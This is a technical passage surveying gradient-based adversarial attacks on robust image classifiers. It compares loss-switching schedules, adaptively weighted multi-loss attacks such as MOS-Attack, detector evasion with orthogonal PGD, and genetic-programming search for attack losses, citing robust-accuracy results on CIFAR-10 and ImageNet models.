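*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives a more specific explanation of why runs stall. The gradient of one of the margin's two logits can be much larger than the gradient of the other and so determine the attack's direction. Suppose that raising a pixel value by one unit raises the strongest rival's logit by 1 and the true class's logit by 3. The margin then falls by 2, so PGD lowers the pixel value, which also lowers the rival's logit. If the true class's logit soon stops falling, lowering the pixel value was the wrong direction.

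Their margin decomposition attack maximises one of the two parts by itself before it turns to the whole:

$$L = \begin{cases} \max_{i \ne y} z_i \ \text{ or } \ {-z_y} & \text{for the first 20 steps} \\ \max_{i \ne y} z_i - z_y & \text{for the remaining 80.} \end{cases}$$

The choice in the first line alternates with each restart. In both stages, the step size starts at twice the budget and decreases smoothly to zero.

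Switching losses makes attacks much stronger against some defences. Against adversarial interpolation training, ordinary PGD left robust accuracy at 73.05%, while margin decomposition reduced it to 45.07%. Even with 100 restarts of 400 steps, PGD left 70.70% on a sample of 1,000 images, so more searching with the same loss did not achieve the same result. On six of 17 CIFAR-10 defences, margin decomposition beat the best of four other untargeted attacks by more than two percentage points.

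Ma and colleagues attribute part of the problem to label smoothing, which trains a model to spread some probability evenly over the wrong classes. Adding it to standard adversarial training raised robust accuracy under PGD from 45.32% to 51.15%. Under margin decomposition, robust accuracy fell from 44.70% to 44.54%, so the apparent improvement came entirely from the weakness of PGD.

Much of the advantage disappears when the attack targets each wrong class separately. On adversarial interpolation training, targeted APGD-DLR left 37.53% accuracy and a targeted version of margin decomposition left 37.54%. The two were within 0.1 points on 13 of the 17 defences, but the targeted decomposition was 0.27 to 1.52 points stronger on the other four. For an evaluator who has enough compute to run targeted attacks, switching losses mainly saves computation.

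Antoniou and colleagues doubt that imbalance is the reason the attack works. CE, the margin and DLR all combine several logits, so they should all be affected by it, yet alternating between them beat margin decomposition on 13 of 15 models by an average of 0.15 points. However, none of those 15 models is among the six on which Ma and colleagues found a serious imbalance. Antoniou and colleagues also describe the first stage as half the run, whereas Ma and colleagues recommend a fifth of it.

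Xie and colleagues, including Ma and Huang, later compared margin decomposition, with a first stage of 25 steps, to alternating losses on 29 newer models. Margin decomposition did better on 15 of the 18 CIFAR models, while alternating losses did better on eight of the 11 ImageNet models. Neither schedule is reliably stronger on ordinary robust models.

### Hybrid APGD: changing the first steps

Al-Najjar and Jelasity use a much shorter first stage, consisting only of the gradient that APGD computes at the starting point before its main loop. For a randomised model, APGD averages this gradient over several passes. Variant A uses CE for the initial gradient and untargeted DLR in the main loop. Variant B swaps the two losses. The rest of APGD is unchanged.

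Variant A+ adds a few steps between the initial gradient and the DLR loop. At each of these steps, it finds the class that currently ranks tenth for each image and minimises the targeted DLR loss for that class. This pushes the image away from an unlikely class. It also tends to raise the true class's logit, which attacks normally try to lower. The designers of A³ found that successful starting directions sometimes raised this logit too, and Ma and colleagues show an image on which raising it makes the attack succeed.

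The extra steps end when the tenth-ranked classes become more stable. Let $s_k$ be the share of images in a batch whose tenth-ranked class is the same at step $k$ as at the step before. A+ switches to DLR as soon as $s_k$ rises by more than the average size of its earlier changes. For example, if the shares were 0.60, 0.62, 0.63 and 0.75, the changes would be 0.02, 0.01 and 0.12. A+ would switch at the third change because 0.12 exceeds 0.015, the average of the first two. The attack finds the switching step on the first batch of 128 images and reuses it for all other batches.

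The table shows results for a CIFAR-10 WideResNet-28-10 (WRN-28-10) model that classifies 92.44% of unaltered images correctly. Each run has 100 steps and a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Initial gradient | Main loop | Robust accuracy | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | CE | CE | 70.28% | 272 |
| Variant B | DLR | CE | 69.55% | 274 |
| APGD-DLR | DLR | DLR | 68.23% | 276 |
| Variant A | CE | DLR | 67.67% | 276 |
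| Variant A+ | CE | Steps away from the tenth class, then DLR | 67.44% | 275 |
| Targeted APGD | Targeted DLR | Targeted DLR | 67.29% | 1,938 |

A+ came within 0.15 points of targeted APGD in a seventh of the time. On all 12 models that Al-Najjar and Jelasity tested, A+ was stronger than A, which was stronger than APGD-DLR. A+ was within 0.2 points of targeted APGD on 11 of the models and 0.70 points behind on the other, which classifies photographs of house numbers.

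Al-Najjar and Jelasity conclude from Variant B that CE is better for initialisation and DLR for the main loop. The figures support the claim about the main loop better than the claim about initialisation. B is weaker than plain APGD-DLR because it spends nearly the whole run on CE, the weaker loss on this model. But B is also 0.73 points stronger than APGD-CE, a larger gain than the 0.56 points that A achieves over APGD-DLR. Starting with a different loss helped in both orders, but the choice of loss for the main loop had a larger effect.

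Antoniou and colleagues test order more fairly, because they give each loss 50 steps whichever comes first. CE followed by the margin loss was stronger than the reverse on all 15 CIFAR-10 models, by 0.4 points on average, but the reverse still beat either loss alone. Order also mattered for margin decomposition, where starting with the full margin and ending with its separate parts made the result about two points worse on adversarial interpolation training.

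The special steps in A+ may not be necessary. Xie and colleagues attacked what appears to be the same WRN-28-10 model. PGD with alternating losses reduced its accuracy to 67.46%, two images in 10,000 more than A+, and margin decomposition reduced it to 67.42%. A+ also adds little to an evaluation that already includes targeted APGD. Accuracy was 67.27% under targeted APGD combined with APGD-DLR, and 67.25% under targeted APGD combined with A+.

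### Choosing and testing a schedule

The exact switching point seems to matter little once both stages have enough steps. Ma and colleagues varied the first stage of margin decomposition from 5 to 50 steps out of 100, and found that 20 worked best on three defences and 25 on a fourth. Xie and colleagues varied the first stage from 15 to 35 steps in a version that uses probabilities instead of logits, and robust accuracy on three CIFAR-10 models changed by at most 0.07 points. Reasonable defaults are a first stage of 20 to 25 steps for margin decomposition and an even split for CE followed by the margin.

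An evaluator who tunes the switching point should use images excluded from the final test and choose the point that makes the model misclassify the most images. Switching when the average loss levels off is less reliable. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, two adversarially trained models had nearly the same average CE at the end of the attack but different robust accuracy.

If the step size has already shrunk by the time of the switch, the attack can't move the image far with the new loss, which is why margin decomposition goes back to large steps at the start of its second stage. With APGD, the evaluator should also reset the record of the best loss. CE is always positive, while DLR is negative or zero as long as the classifier is right, so a CE value left in the record would exceed every later DLR value until the image is misclassified. APGD would then return to a point from before the switch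 each time it halved its step size.

Comparing a schedule with a single loss fairly requires giving both the same number of gradient evaluations, the same starting points and the same number of restarts. If the schedule uses five restarts of 100 steps, each single loss should too. Splitting a fixed 100 steps into more restarts usually weakens the attack. When Xie and colleagues divided 100 steps among five restarts, robust accuracy on the WRN-28-10 model rose from 67.33% to 67.65%. For every attack, an image should count as broken if any point along the run fools the classifier, because a later stage can undo an earlier success.

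Two further controls help explain any gain from switching. The first runs each stage separately from the original image, with the same total number of steps, to measure how much of the gain comes from starting each stage where the previous one ended. The second keeps one loss throughout but resets the step size at the planned switching point, to measure how much comes from the larger steps alone. The test models should include a defence such as adversarial interpolation training, because on ordinary robust models the results of most good schedules differ by only a few tenths of a point.

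## Maximising several losses at once with adaptive weights

Instead of using losses one after another, an attack can use several in the same step. It adds them with weights $w_i$ and follows the gradient of the sum:

$$L = \sum_i w_i L_i, \qquad \nabla_x L = \sum_i w_i \nabla_x L_i.$$

All the losses depend on the same logits, so one backward pass gives the gradient of their weighted sum. Maximising eight losses together takes no more gradient evaluations than maximising one. The difficulty is choosing the weights.

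### Fixed weights and the problem of scale

Equal weights work badly when the losses have different scales. The table shows how fast each loss changes as one logit rises. It covers the earlier classifier with logits 14, 2, −1 and −3, where the first class is the true one, and its copy with every logit multiplied by 10.

| Loss | True class | Strongest rival | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin, either classifier | −1 | 1 | 0 |
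| DLR, original logits | −0.013 | 0.067 | −0.053 |
| DLR, logits multiplied by 10 | −0.0013 | 0.0067 | −0.0053 |

If the attacker adds the margin and DLR on the second classifier, DLR changes the combined gradient by less than 1%, so PGD takes almost the same steps as with the margin alone. To make DLR's gradient with respect to the strongest rival's logit as large as the margin's, the attacker would have to multiply DLR by 150 on this classifier, but by 15 on the first. The factor needed also changes during a run, because DLR's gradient grows as the gap between the largest and third-largest logits narrows.

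### Giving more weight to the objective doing worst

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization*, let the attack set its own weights. Their objectives are not different loss formulas for one model. They want one perturbed image that fools several models, one perturbation that works on several images, or an adversarial example that survives changes such as cropping and flipping. In each case the attack has to meet every objective, so the objective with the lowest loss matters most. With $m$ objectives, and with signs reversed so that the attacker maximises, their problem is

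$$\max_{x'} \; \min_{w} \; \Big[ \sum_{i=1}^m w_i L_i(x') + \frac{\gamma}{2} \sum_{i=1}^m \Big(w_i - \frac{1}{m}\Big)^2 \Big],$$

where the weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. Without the second term, the inner minimisation would put all the weight on the lowest loss, and the weight could jump to another loss at the next step. The second term penalises unequal weights. For three losses of 1, 2 and 4, $\gamma = 3$ gives weights of 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and a larger $\gamma$ brings them closer to equality.

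The algorithm solves the inner problem approximately, by alternating between one PGD step on the image and one small step on the weights. As a result, it takes 1.31 times as long as PGD with equal weights. The user has to set $\gamma$ and the step size for the weights.

In one test, each perturbed image had to fool four classifiers of handwritten digits, under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.2. With equal weights, 48.17% of the test images fooled all four. Two of the classifiers got almost everything wrong, but the other two still had accuracies of 41.10% and 35.03%. Min-max weighting reduced those two accuracies to 7.39% and 5.81%, and raised the share of images that fooled all four to 90.16%.

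Wang and colleagues also tested fixed weights, set to the average of those the min-max attack had settled on. This version succeeded on 77.84% of the images. The min-max attack's other 12 percentage points came from adapting the weights, either during the run or to each image.

Concentrating on the worst objective can also waste effort on one that cannot be achieved. When Wang and colleagues looked for a single perturbation that would make a GoogLeNet classifier misclassify ten images at once, min-max weighting raised the share of groups in which all ten were misclassified from 0.4% to 2.4%. But the share of individual images misclassified fell from 59.01% to 45.46%.

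### Using gradients and unmet goals instead

Min-max weighting compares the values of the losses, which makes sense only if equal values mean equal progress. In *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization*, Bui, Le and colleagues (2023) attacked four networks of different designs and found no clear relation between a network's cross-entropy and how often the attack fooled it.

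Another approach chooses the weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible. If two gradients are at right angles and have lengths 7 and 1, the weights are 0.02 and 0.98, and the weighted gradients have lengths 0.14 and 0.98. The shorter gradient then has seven times the influence of the longer one, the reverse of what equal weights would give.

This happened when Bui and colleagues attacked four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with CE. EfficientNet's gradient was much shorter than those of the other networks and received about half the total weight. The attack fooled all four networks on 25.16% of the images, less than the 28.21% it achieved with equal weights. They then added a penalty that moves weight away from networks the image already fools and towards the rest. This raised the success rate to 38.01%, compared with 35.75% for min-max weighting.

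Attention to unmet goals matters even more when the aims conflict. For example, if a defence adds a detector that rejects suspicious images, the attacker must fool both the classifier and the detector with the same image. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) reports that a fixed weighted sum often wastes the perturbation budget by fooling one of them by far more than necessary while failing to fool the other. The paper's selective attack takes a step against the classifier if it still labels the image correctly, and otherwise against the detector. Each step may undo the one before, so the paper's orthogonal attack also removes the part of the step that would affect the other aim. If $a$ is the gradient for fooling the classifier and $b$ the gradient for fooling the detector, a step against the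 classifier follows $a - \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}\, b$. With $a = (2, 0)$ and $b = (-1, 1)$, this direction is $(1, 1)$. A small enough step along it still makes progress against the classifier and leaves the detector's score almost unchanged. If the two gradients are exactly opposed, nothing remains to follow. Bryniarski and colleagues reduced the accuracy of four published defences to 0%, while the detectors did worse than random guessing. On one of these defences, Honeypot, with the detector set to reject half of all ordinary images, the orthogonal attack reached its chosen wrong class undetected in 93% of attempts, compared with 50.5% for the selective attack.

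For a single classifier, however, the surrogate losses CE, the margin and DLR all serve the same goal, so a rule based on unmet goals can't be used to choose between them. The attacker also doesn't need every loss to be high, since a positive margin is enough. Raising the lowest loss is therefore only a heuristic here, though it may help if it keeps the search moving when another loss has stalled.

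### MOS-Attack: several losses and several images

Guo, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *MOS-Attack*, apply this heuristic to as many as eight losses. Their attack also keeps a small set of differently perturbed copies of the same image, $x_1, \dots, x_K$, and asks only that each loss be high on at least one copy. The aim is to maximise

$$\min_i \max_k L_i(x_k).$$

The minimum and maximum make this function awkward for gradient methods, because its gradient changes abruptly whenever a different loss or copy takes over. MOS-Attack replaces both with smooth approximations. The smooth maximum of loss $i$ over the copies is

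$$M_i = \mu \log \sum_{k=1}^K e^{L_i(x_k)/\mu},$$

where $\mu$ is a positive number that controls the amount of smoothing. This is never below the true maximum and exceeds it by at most $\mu \log K$. The smooth minimum over the $m$ losses is

$$g = -\mu \log \sum_{i=1}^m e^{-M_i/\mu},$$

which is never above the lowest $M_i$ and falls short of it by at most $\mu \log m$. Differentiating $g$ with respect to one copy gives

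$$\nabla_{x_k} g = \sum_i w_i \, q_{ik} \, \nabla L_i(x_k), \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{-M_i/\mu}}{\sum_j e^{-M_j/\mu}}, \qquad q_{ik} = \frac{e^{L_i(x_k)/\mu}}{\sum_l e^{L_i(x_l)/\mu}}.$$

The factor $w_i$ gives more weight to losses that are low across the whole set. The factor $q_{ik}$ concentrates each loss's influence on the copy where that loss is already highest, so different copies can specialise in different losses. Suppose there are two losses and two copies, and $\mu = 1$.

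| | Loss 1 | Loss 2 | Weight of loss 1's gradient | Weight of loss 2's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy A | 1 | 4 | 0.005 | 0.718 |
| Copy B | 5 | 0 | 0.264 | 0.013 |

Copy A follows loss 2 almost exclusively, and copy B does the same with loss 1. The attack moves all the copies at once using APGD's rules for momentum and step size, with $g$ in place of a single loss. It then projects each copy back into the budget separately.

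With only one copy, specialisation is impossible. Then $M_i$ equals $L_i$, every $q_{ik}$ is 1, and the weight of each loss's gradient is proportional to $e^{-L_i/\mu}$. The calculation for losses of 1, 2 and 4 with $\mu = 1$ is as follows.

| Loss value | $e^{-L}$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.04 |

### Min-max weighting in another form

These are also the weights that min-max weighting would give with a different penalty. Replace the squared penalty with $\mu \sum_i w_i \log w_i$, the negative of the weights' entropy, which is lowest when they are all equal. The inner problem becomes

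$$\min_w \Big[ \sum_i w_i L_i + \mu \sum_i w_i \log w_i \Big].$$

To find the minimum subject to the weights adding up to 1, set the derivative for each weight equal to the same constant $c$:

$$L_i + \mu(\log w_i + 1) = c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w_i = \frac{e^{-L_i/\mu}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_j e^{-L_j/\mu}.$$

Substituting $\log w_i = -L_i/\mu - \log Z$ into the expression cancels the losses and leaves $-\mu \log Z$, which is $g$ for a single copy. One-copy MOS-Attack is therefore min-max weighting with an entropy penalty. Because the weights have an exact formula, updating them requires no separate step size. Unlike the squared penalty, the entropy penalty never reduces a weight to exactly zero.

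Guo and colleagues describe their method as combining many losses without additional parameters. The user doesn't have to set a weight for each loss, but $\mu$ is still a parameter and can change the weights greatly. For losses of 1, 2 and 4, $\mu = 0.1$ puts more than 99.99% of the weight on the lowest loss, while $\mu = 10$ gives weights of 0.38, 0.34 and 0.28. The user also has to choose the number of copies.

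The weights also depend on how each loss is written. Subtracting 3 from the third loss would raise its weight from 0.04 to 0.42 without changing its gradient or where it is maximised. The scale of the logits matters too. For the classifier with logits 14, 2, −1 and −3, and with $\mu = 1$, the margin gets more than 99.99% of the weight when combined with CE and DLR. Dividing the logits by 10 changes the weights to 0.54 for the margin, 0.36 for DLR and 0.10 for CE. So some losses can still have almost no effect on the attack because of their scale, as with fixed weights.

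### Tests on 17 models

Guo and colleagues tested MOS-Attack on 12 CIFAR-10 models, using 10,000 test images and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, and on five ImageNet models, using 5,000 test images and a budget of 4/255. The eight losses were CE, the margin, DLR, a version of CE that also rewards confidence in the strongest wrong class, and four formulas that Xia and colleagues had found by automatic search. Every run had 50 iterations, so one copy needs about 50 gradient evaluations per image and five copies need 250. Running APGD separately with each of the eight losses needs 400.

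They report attack success rates, which count all test images, including those the model gets wrong without an attack. A figure from another paper supports this reading. For the WRN-28-10 model listed below as Wang2023, their success rate with APGD-CE is 29.72%, and Al-Najjar and Jelasity report a robust accuracy of 70.28% under the same attack with more steps. The two add up to exactly 100%. The table shows selected results converted to robust accuracy, in per cent.

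| Model | APGD-CE, five restarts | MOS-Attack, one copy | MOS-Attack, five copies | Eight separate APGD runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen2020 (CIFAR-10) | 54.05 | 51.91 | 51.86 | 51.96 |
| Sehwag2022, WRN-34-10 (CIFAR-10) | 63.04 | 61.03 | 60.62 | 60.64 |
| Wang2023 (CIFAR-10) | 70.09 | 67.75 | 67.51 | 67.56 |
| Salman2020, ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 38.42 | 35.50 | 35.06 | 35.08 |
| Engstrom2019 (ImageNet) | 32.18 | 30.14 | 30.08 | 29.88 |

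Guo and colleagues ranked six attacks on each model, with 1 as the best rank. On CIFAR-10, MOS-Attack with five copies had an average rank of 1.58, ahead of the eight separate runs at 2.00. On ImageNet, the separate runs were ahead, at 1.40 to MOS-Attack's 1.60. The ranks exaggerate small differences. On average, MOS-Attack led by 0.02 percentage points on CIFAR-10, or about two images in 10,000, and trailed by 0.05 points on ImageNet. Its advantage over the separate runs is that it reached nearly the same result with fewer gradient evaluations.

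The lead over APGD-CE is much larger, but the published column of differences contains errors. For Chen2020, the success rate of MOS-Attack with five copies is 2.19 points higher than that of APGD-CE with five restarts, but the column lists 3.49. For the next model, Gowal2020 with a WRN-28-10, the difference is 2.49, but the column lists 2.19, which may be the Chen2020 figure entered one row too low. For the ImageNet ResNet-18, the difference is 3.78 instead of the listed 3.87, and one other entry is off by 0.01. After these corrections, the lead ranges from 1.85 to 3.78 points and averages 2.56 on CIFAR-10 and 2.78 on ImageNet.

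But CE is a weak baseline for models like these. Al-Najjar and Jelasity's A+ attack got slightly below MOS-Attack's 67.51% on Wang2023, using 100 steps on one image instead of MOS-Attack's 50 steps on each of five copies.

### Eight runs combined, or the best of eight?

The column for eight separate APGD runs is ambiguous. Guo and colleagues describe it as combining the best outcomes of an ensemble, which suggests that an image counts as broken if any of the eight runs broke it. But beside each figure they identify, by number, the loss with the highest success rate, which suggests that the figure is the result for that loss alone.

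The disputed column probably shows the best single loss rather than an ensemble of all eight, though the evidence is not conclusive. On three large CIFAR-10 models, one 50-step run that maximised three of the eight losses together came within 0.03 points of the column's figure. A true ensemble should have been further ahead, since even repeating APGD-CE five times gained 0.17 points on average. Guo and colleagues also ran each of the eight losses with five restarts and kept the best result for each image, which they explicitly describe as choosing from 40 candidates. This raised the success rate by an average of only 0.24 points over the disputed column. That is a small gain for 40 runs over one, but it would be rather large if the column already combined all eight losses.

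If the column is a true ensemble of eight attacks, MOS-Attack with one copy came within half a point of it using an eighth of the computation. If the column shows the best single loss, the one-copy version did worse than that loss on 16 of the 17 models, with the same number of gradient evaluations. It would still be useful when the evaluator doesn't know the best loss in advance, since four different losses each came first on at least one model.

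On CIFAR-10, going from one copy to five raised the success rate by an average of 0.24 percentage points, and going from five to eight added about 0.01. Part of the first gain may come from having five starting points, as with ordinary restarts. Comparing the five-copy version with five independent runs of the one-copy version would show how much the specialisation of the copies adds.

### From eight losses to three

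Guo and colleagues then looked for losses that the attack could drop. They started with the eight perturbed copies that MOS-Attack had produced for each test image and put the loss values on a common scale. They then used an optimisation to choose the fewest copies that kept every loss close to its highest value among the eight. For each chosen copy, they recorded which losses exceeded 75% of their highest values.

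Of the chosen copies, 61.3% on CIFAR-10 and 57.8% on ImageNet scored highly on all eight losses. The losses therefore conflict less than a method built to balance them might suggest, which helps explain why one copy does nearly as well as five. Among the remaining copies, the most common pattern was a high score on CE, the margin, DLR, the modified CE and two of the searched losses. The next most common was a high score on only the other two searched losses. Guo and colleagues chose three losses that cover both groups: the two searched losses from the first and one from the second.

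They compared this choice with a version of MOS-Attack that used CE, the margin and DLR. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent on the four models they tested. The first three attacks each use 50 gradient evaluations per image, and the last uses 250.

| Model | APGD-CE | CE, margin and DLR together | Three searched losses together | Eight losses, five copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal2021, WRN-70-16 (CIFAR-10) | 68.57 | 68.81 | 66.49 | 66.49 |
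| Gowal2020, WRN-70-16 (CIFAR-10) | 68.11 | 68.37 | 66.09 | 66.08 |
| Rebuffi2021, WRN-70-16 (CIFAR-10) | 69.55 | 69.77 | 66.97 | 66.90 |
| Salman2020, WRN-50-2 (ImageNet) | 40.98 | 41.18 | 39.14 | 38.86 |

The three searched losses did almost as well as all eight on the CIFAR-10 models, with a fifth of the computation. They were 0.28 points behind on ImageNet. These three were chosen using results from the same datasets and models, so a test on new models would be more convincing.

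Maximising CE, the margin and DLR together was slightly worse than using CE alone on all four models. Antoniou and colleagues had more success using CE and the margin one after the other. Since maximising the standard losses together did not help, most of MOS-Attack's lead over APGD-CE seems to come from the searched formulas. If the column for eight separate runs shows the best single loss, one searched loss alone left the two Gowal models with robust accuracies of 66.50% and 66.06%, practically the same as the three searched losses together.

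## Searching for a new loss formula

Xia and colleagues used AutoLoss-AR (AR stands for adversarial risk) to find the searched formulas that MOS-Attack uses. They adapted it from AutoLoss-Zero, a 2021 program by Hao Li and colleagues that searches for losses to train models for tasks such as object detection. AutoLoss-AR leaves the model unchanged and searches for a loss that helps PGD find more adversarial examples.

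### Building a loss from 12 operations

AutoLoss-AR represents each loss as a tree. Its inputs are the list of logits $h$, the label $q$, and the constants 0 and 1. The label is a list with a 1 for the true class and a 0 for every other class. Each node applies one of 12 operations.

| What the operation does | Operations |
|---|---|
| Combines two inputs | Addition, multiplication |
| Changes each entry separately | Negative, absolute value, reciprocal, square root, square, exponential, logarithm |
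| Works across all classes | Maximum, sum, softmax |

CE, for example, is $-q \times \log(\mathrm{softmax}(h))$. If the logits are 2, 1, 0 and −1 and the first class is the true one, the softmax gives 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. Their logarithms are −0.44, −1.44, −2.44 and −3.44. Multiplying by $q$ turns every entry except the first into zero, and the negative sign makes the first 0.44. AutoLoss-AR sums the entries if the output still has one per class, so the loss is 0.44.

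The margin is harder to express because the formula has to exclude the true class before taking the maximum. It can do this by subtracting a large constant $c$ from the true class's logit, as in $\max(h - cq) - \mathrm{sum}(h \times q)$. The constant can be built from ones, for instance as $\exp(\exp(1+1))$, which is about 1,618. DLR is even harder to reproduce because no operation returns the third-largest logit.

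Xia and colleagues add a small constant inside the reciprocal, square root and logarithm so that a zero doesn't cause an error. Other formulas can still produce infinite or undefined values, for example by taking the exponential of an exponential.

### How the search works

AutoLoss-AR uses genetic programming, which applies a genetic algorithm to formulas represented as trees. It starts with 100 random trees and runs for 50 generations. No tree may be more than 25 levels deep.

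To score a tree, the program runs 10-step PGD on 1,000 images with the tree's formula as the loss. The score is the share of images that the model misclassifies afterwards. This is $R''$, the risk that an actual attack measures, so the values of the loss itself don't affect the score. A formula that produces invalid values scores 0, which is worse than a useless loss would score, because the share includes images that the model misclassifies without an attack.

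The program then holds tournaments. In each one, it draws three trees at random and selects the one with the highest score. It changes the selected trees in two ways:

- Crossover, with a probability of 0.5, swaps a branch of one tree for a branch of another. Given $\exp(-\max(\mathrm{softmax}(h)))$ and $-q \times \log(\mathrm{softmax}(h+h))$, it could swap the two softmax branches to get $\exp(-\max(\mathrm{softmax}(h+h)))$ and ordinary CE.
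- Mutation, with a probability of 0.3, makes a random change to a tree.

Scoring one tree takes 10,000 gradient evaluations, so a search that scores 100 trees in the initial population and 100 in each of 50 generations takes about 51 million. This is equivalent to running 100-step PGD on the whole CIFAR-10 test set 51 times.

The scores are noisy because each is based on only 1,000 images. If two formulas give different results on 3% of the images, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about half a percentage point. The program also keeps the highest of several thousand scores, which favours formulas that happened to score well on those images. Xia and colleagues therefore retested the winners with 100 steps on the full test set, but they don't say whether the 1,000 images came from that set.

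### Searches on ten models

They ran the search on ten adversarially trained models. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent. The "best hand-made" column is the lowest of five results: PGD with CE or margin loss, and APGD with CE, margin loss or DLR. They tested the searched loss only with PGD.

| Model | Dataset and budget | Best hand-made | Searched | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addepalli2021 | CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 51.70 | 51.31 | 0.39 |
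| Cui2021 | CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 53.75 | 52.79 | 0.96 |
| Huang2020 | CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 53.95 | 53.10 | 0.85 |
| Sehwag2021 | CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 56.37 | 54.76 | 1.61 |
| Wu2020 | CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 56.80 | 56.32 | 0.48 |
| Zhang2019 | CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 53.54 | 52.94 | 0.60 |
| Sehwag2021 | CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 74.09 | 73.48 | 0.61 |
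| Wu2020 | CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 73.91 | 73.69 | 0.22 |
| Addepalli2021 | CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 27.95 | 27.36 | 0.59 |
| Cui2021 | CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 28.10 | 27.16 | 0.94 |

The searched loss was stronger on all ten, by about 0.7 points on average. But these are the best losses that Xia and colleagues found, and a single search often does worse. They ran 15 independent searches on each of the six CIFAR-10 models with an $\ell_\infty$ budget. For each model, between 8 and 12 of the searches found a loss that beat the best hand-made one, for a total of 65 out of 90.

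An evaluator should therefore run several searches and compare the best loss from each on images not used in the final test. Even on the model where only 8 of 15 searches succeeded, three searches would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one better loss.

### Five formulas and how well they transfer

A new search for every model would take a lot of computation, so Xia and colleagues simplified some of the winning trees into five formulas, named BS1 to BS5 for "best searched", and tested them on other models.

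| Name | Formula | Contains the label? |
|---|---|---|
| BS1 | $\exp\big(10\,\mathrm{softmax}(h) / \max(\mathrm{softmax}(h))\big)$ | No |
| BS2 | $\exp\big(-\max(\mathrm{softmax}(h + 2\,\mathrm{softmax}(5h)))\big)$ | No |
| BS3 | $\mathrm{softmax}\big(-\mathrm{softmax}(2h\,e^{h})\big) \times \big(\mathrm{softmax}(2h) + 2q\big)$ | Yes |
| BS4 | $\big(\mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{softmax}(2h) + h - q) - q\big)^2$ | Yes |
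| BS5 | $\exp\big(-\max(\mathrm{softmax}(e^{\mathrm{softmax}(e^{h} + h) + 1} + h) + 1)\big)$ | No |

The test covered seven adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models that were not used in the search, at three $\ell_\infty$ budgets. Each formula ran with 100-step PGD and 100-step APGD, giving 210 results. In 207 of them, robust accuracy was lower than under the best hand-made loss for the same model and budget. The three exceptions were all on Engstrom2019 at 12/255, where BS1 (with both algorithms) and BS3 (with PGD) were at most 0.12 points worse.

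The next table gives the average robust accuracy of the seven models under APGD, in per cent.

| Loss | 8/255 | 10/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CE | 56.02 | 45.76 | 35.59 |
| Margin | 54.75 | 44.92 | 35.45 |
| DLR | 55.44 | 45.95 | 36.63 |
| BS1 | 53.60 | 43.36 | 33.78 |
| BS2 | 53.41 | 43.04 | 33.31 |
| BS3 | 53.40 | 43.16 | 33.56 |
| BS4 | 53.48 | 43.12 | 33.45 |
| BS5 | 53.37 | 43.02 | 33.28 |

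All five formulas beat all three hand-made losses at every budget, although the searches had used only 10-step PGD and, for $\ell_\infty$, only a budget of 8/255. Replacing PGD with APGD changed the result of a searched loss by at most 0.31 points.

Xia and colleagues report reductions in robust accuracy of 0.8 to 2.4 points, but they compare the best of ten searched results with the best of five hand-made ones. The extra attempts matter very little, since APGD with BS5 alone left robust accuracy 0.77 to 2.37 points below the best hand-made result for each model and budget. This single attack was still weaker than AutoAttack on Engstrom2019 at 8/255, where it left robust accuracy at 50.12%, compared with 49.25% for AutoAttack.

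The strongest evidence of transfer comes from a different group. For MOS-Attack, Guo and colleagues ran APGD on 17 models with the searched formulas BS1 to BS4 and four hand-made losses. A searched formula was best on every model: BS3 on eight, BS2 on seven, and BS1 and BS4 on one each. Five of the models were ImageNet classifiers with 1,000 classes, ten times as many as in any of the searches. BS2 was best on four of those five.

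Neither group tested defences such as adversarial interpolation training, where the choice of loss makes the largest difference. They also didn't test models with very large logits, and the formulas would fail on some of those. For the logits 140, 20, −10 and −30 from the earlier example, BS3 and BS5 produce undefined values because $e^{140}$ is too large for single precision, while BS1, BS2 and BS4 have a gradient of exactly zero, as CE does. Dividing the logits by the gap between the top two, as Yu and Xu do before computing CE, would prevent both failures.

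### How a loss can work without the label

Surprisingly, BS1, BS2 and BS5 don't contain the label, although the attacker wants the classifier's answer to differ from it. BS2 is the easiest to analyse. The following calculation uses the logits 2, 1, 0 and −1, with the first class as the true one.

1. Multiply the logits by 5 and apply softmax. The leading class gets 0.993 and the next gets 0.007.
2. Double these values and add them to the original logits, which gives about 3.99, 1.01, 0 and −1.
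3. Apply softmax again, which gives 0.929, 0.048, 0.017 and 0.006.
4. Take the largest value, 0.929, and compute $e^{-0.929} = 0.395$.

Raising BS2 means lowering the largest value in step 3, which belongs to the class the classifier currently predicts. As long as the classifier is right, that is the true class, so the attack doesn't need the label. Apart from rounding, the exponential in step 4 makes no difference to PGD or APGD, because it changes neither the signs of the gradient nor which of two images has the higher loss.

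After a misclassification, BS2 favours changes that lower the score of the leading class, which is now a wrong one. The table shows four sets of logits, from clearly right to clearly wrong.

| Logits, true class first | 0-1 loss | CE | BS2 | BS3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0, −1 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.395 | 0.353 |
| 1.5, 1.4, 0, −1 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.544 | 0.442 |
| 1.4, 1.5, 0, −1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.544 | 0.735 |
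| 1, 2, 0, −1 | 1 | 1.44 | 0.395 | 0.728 |

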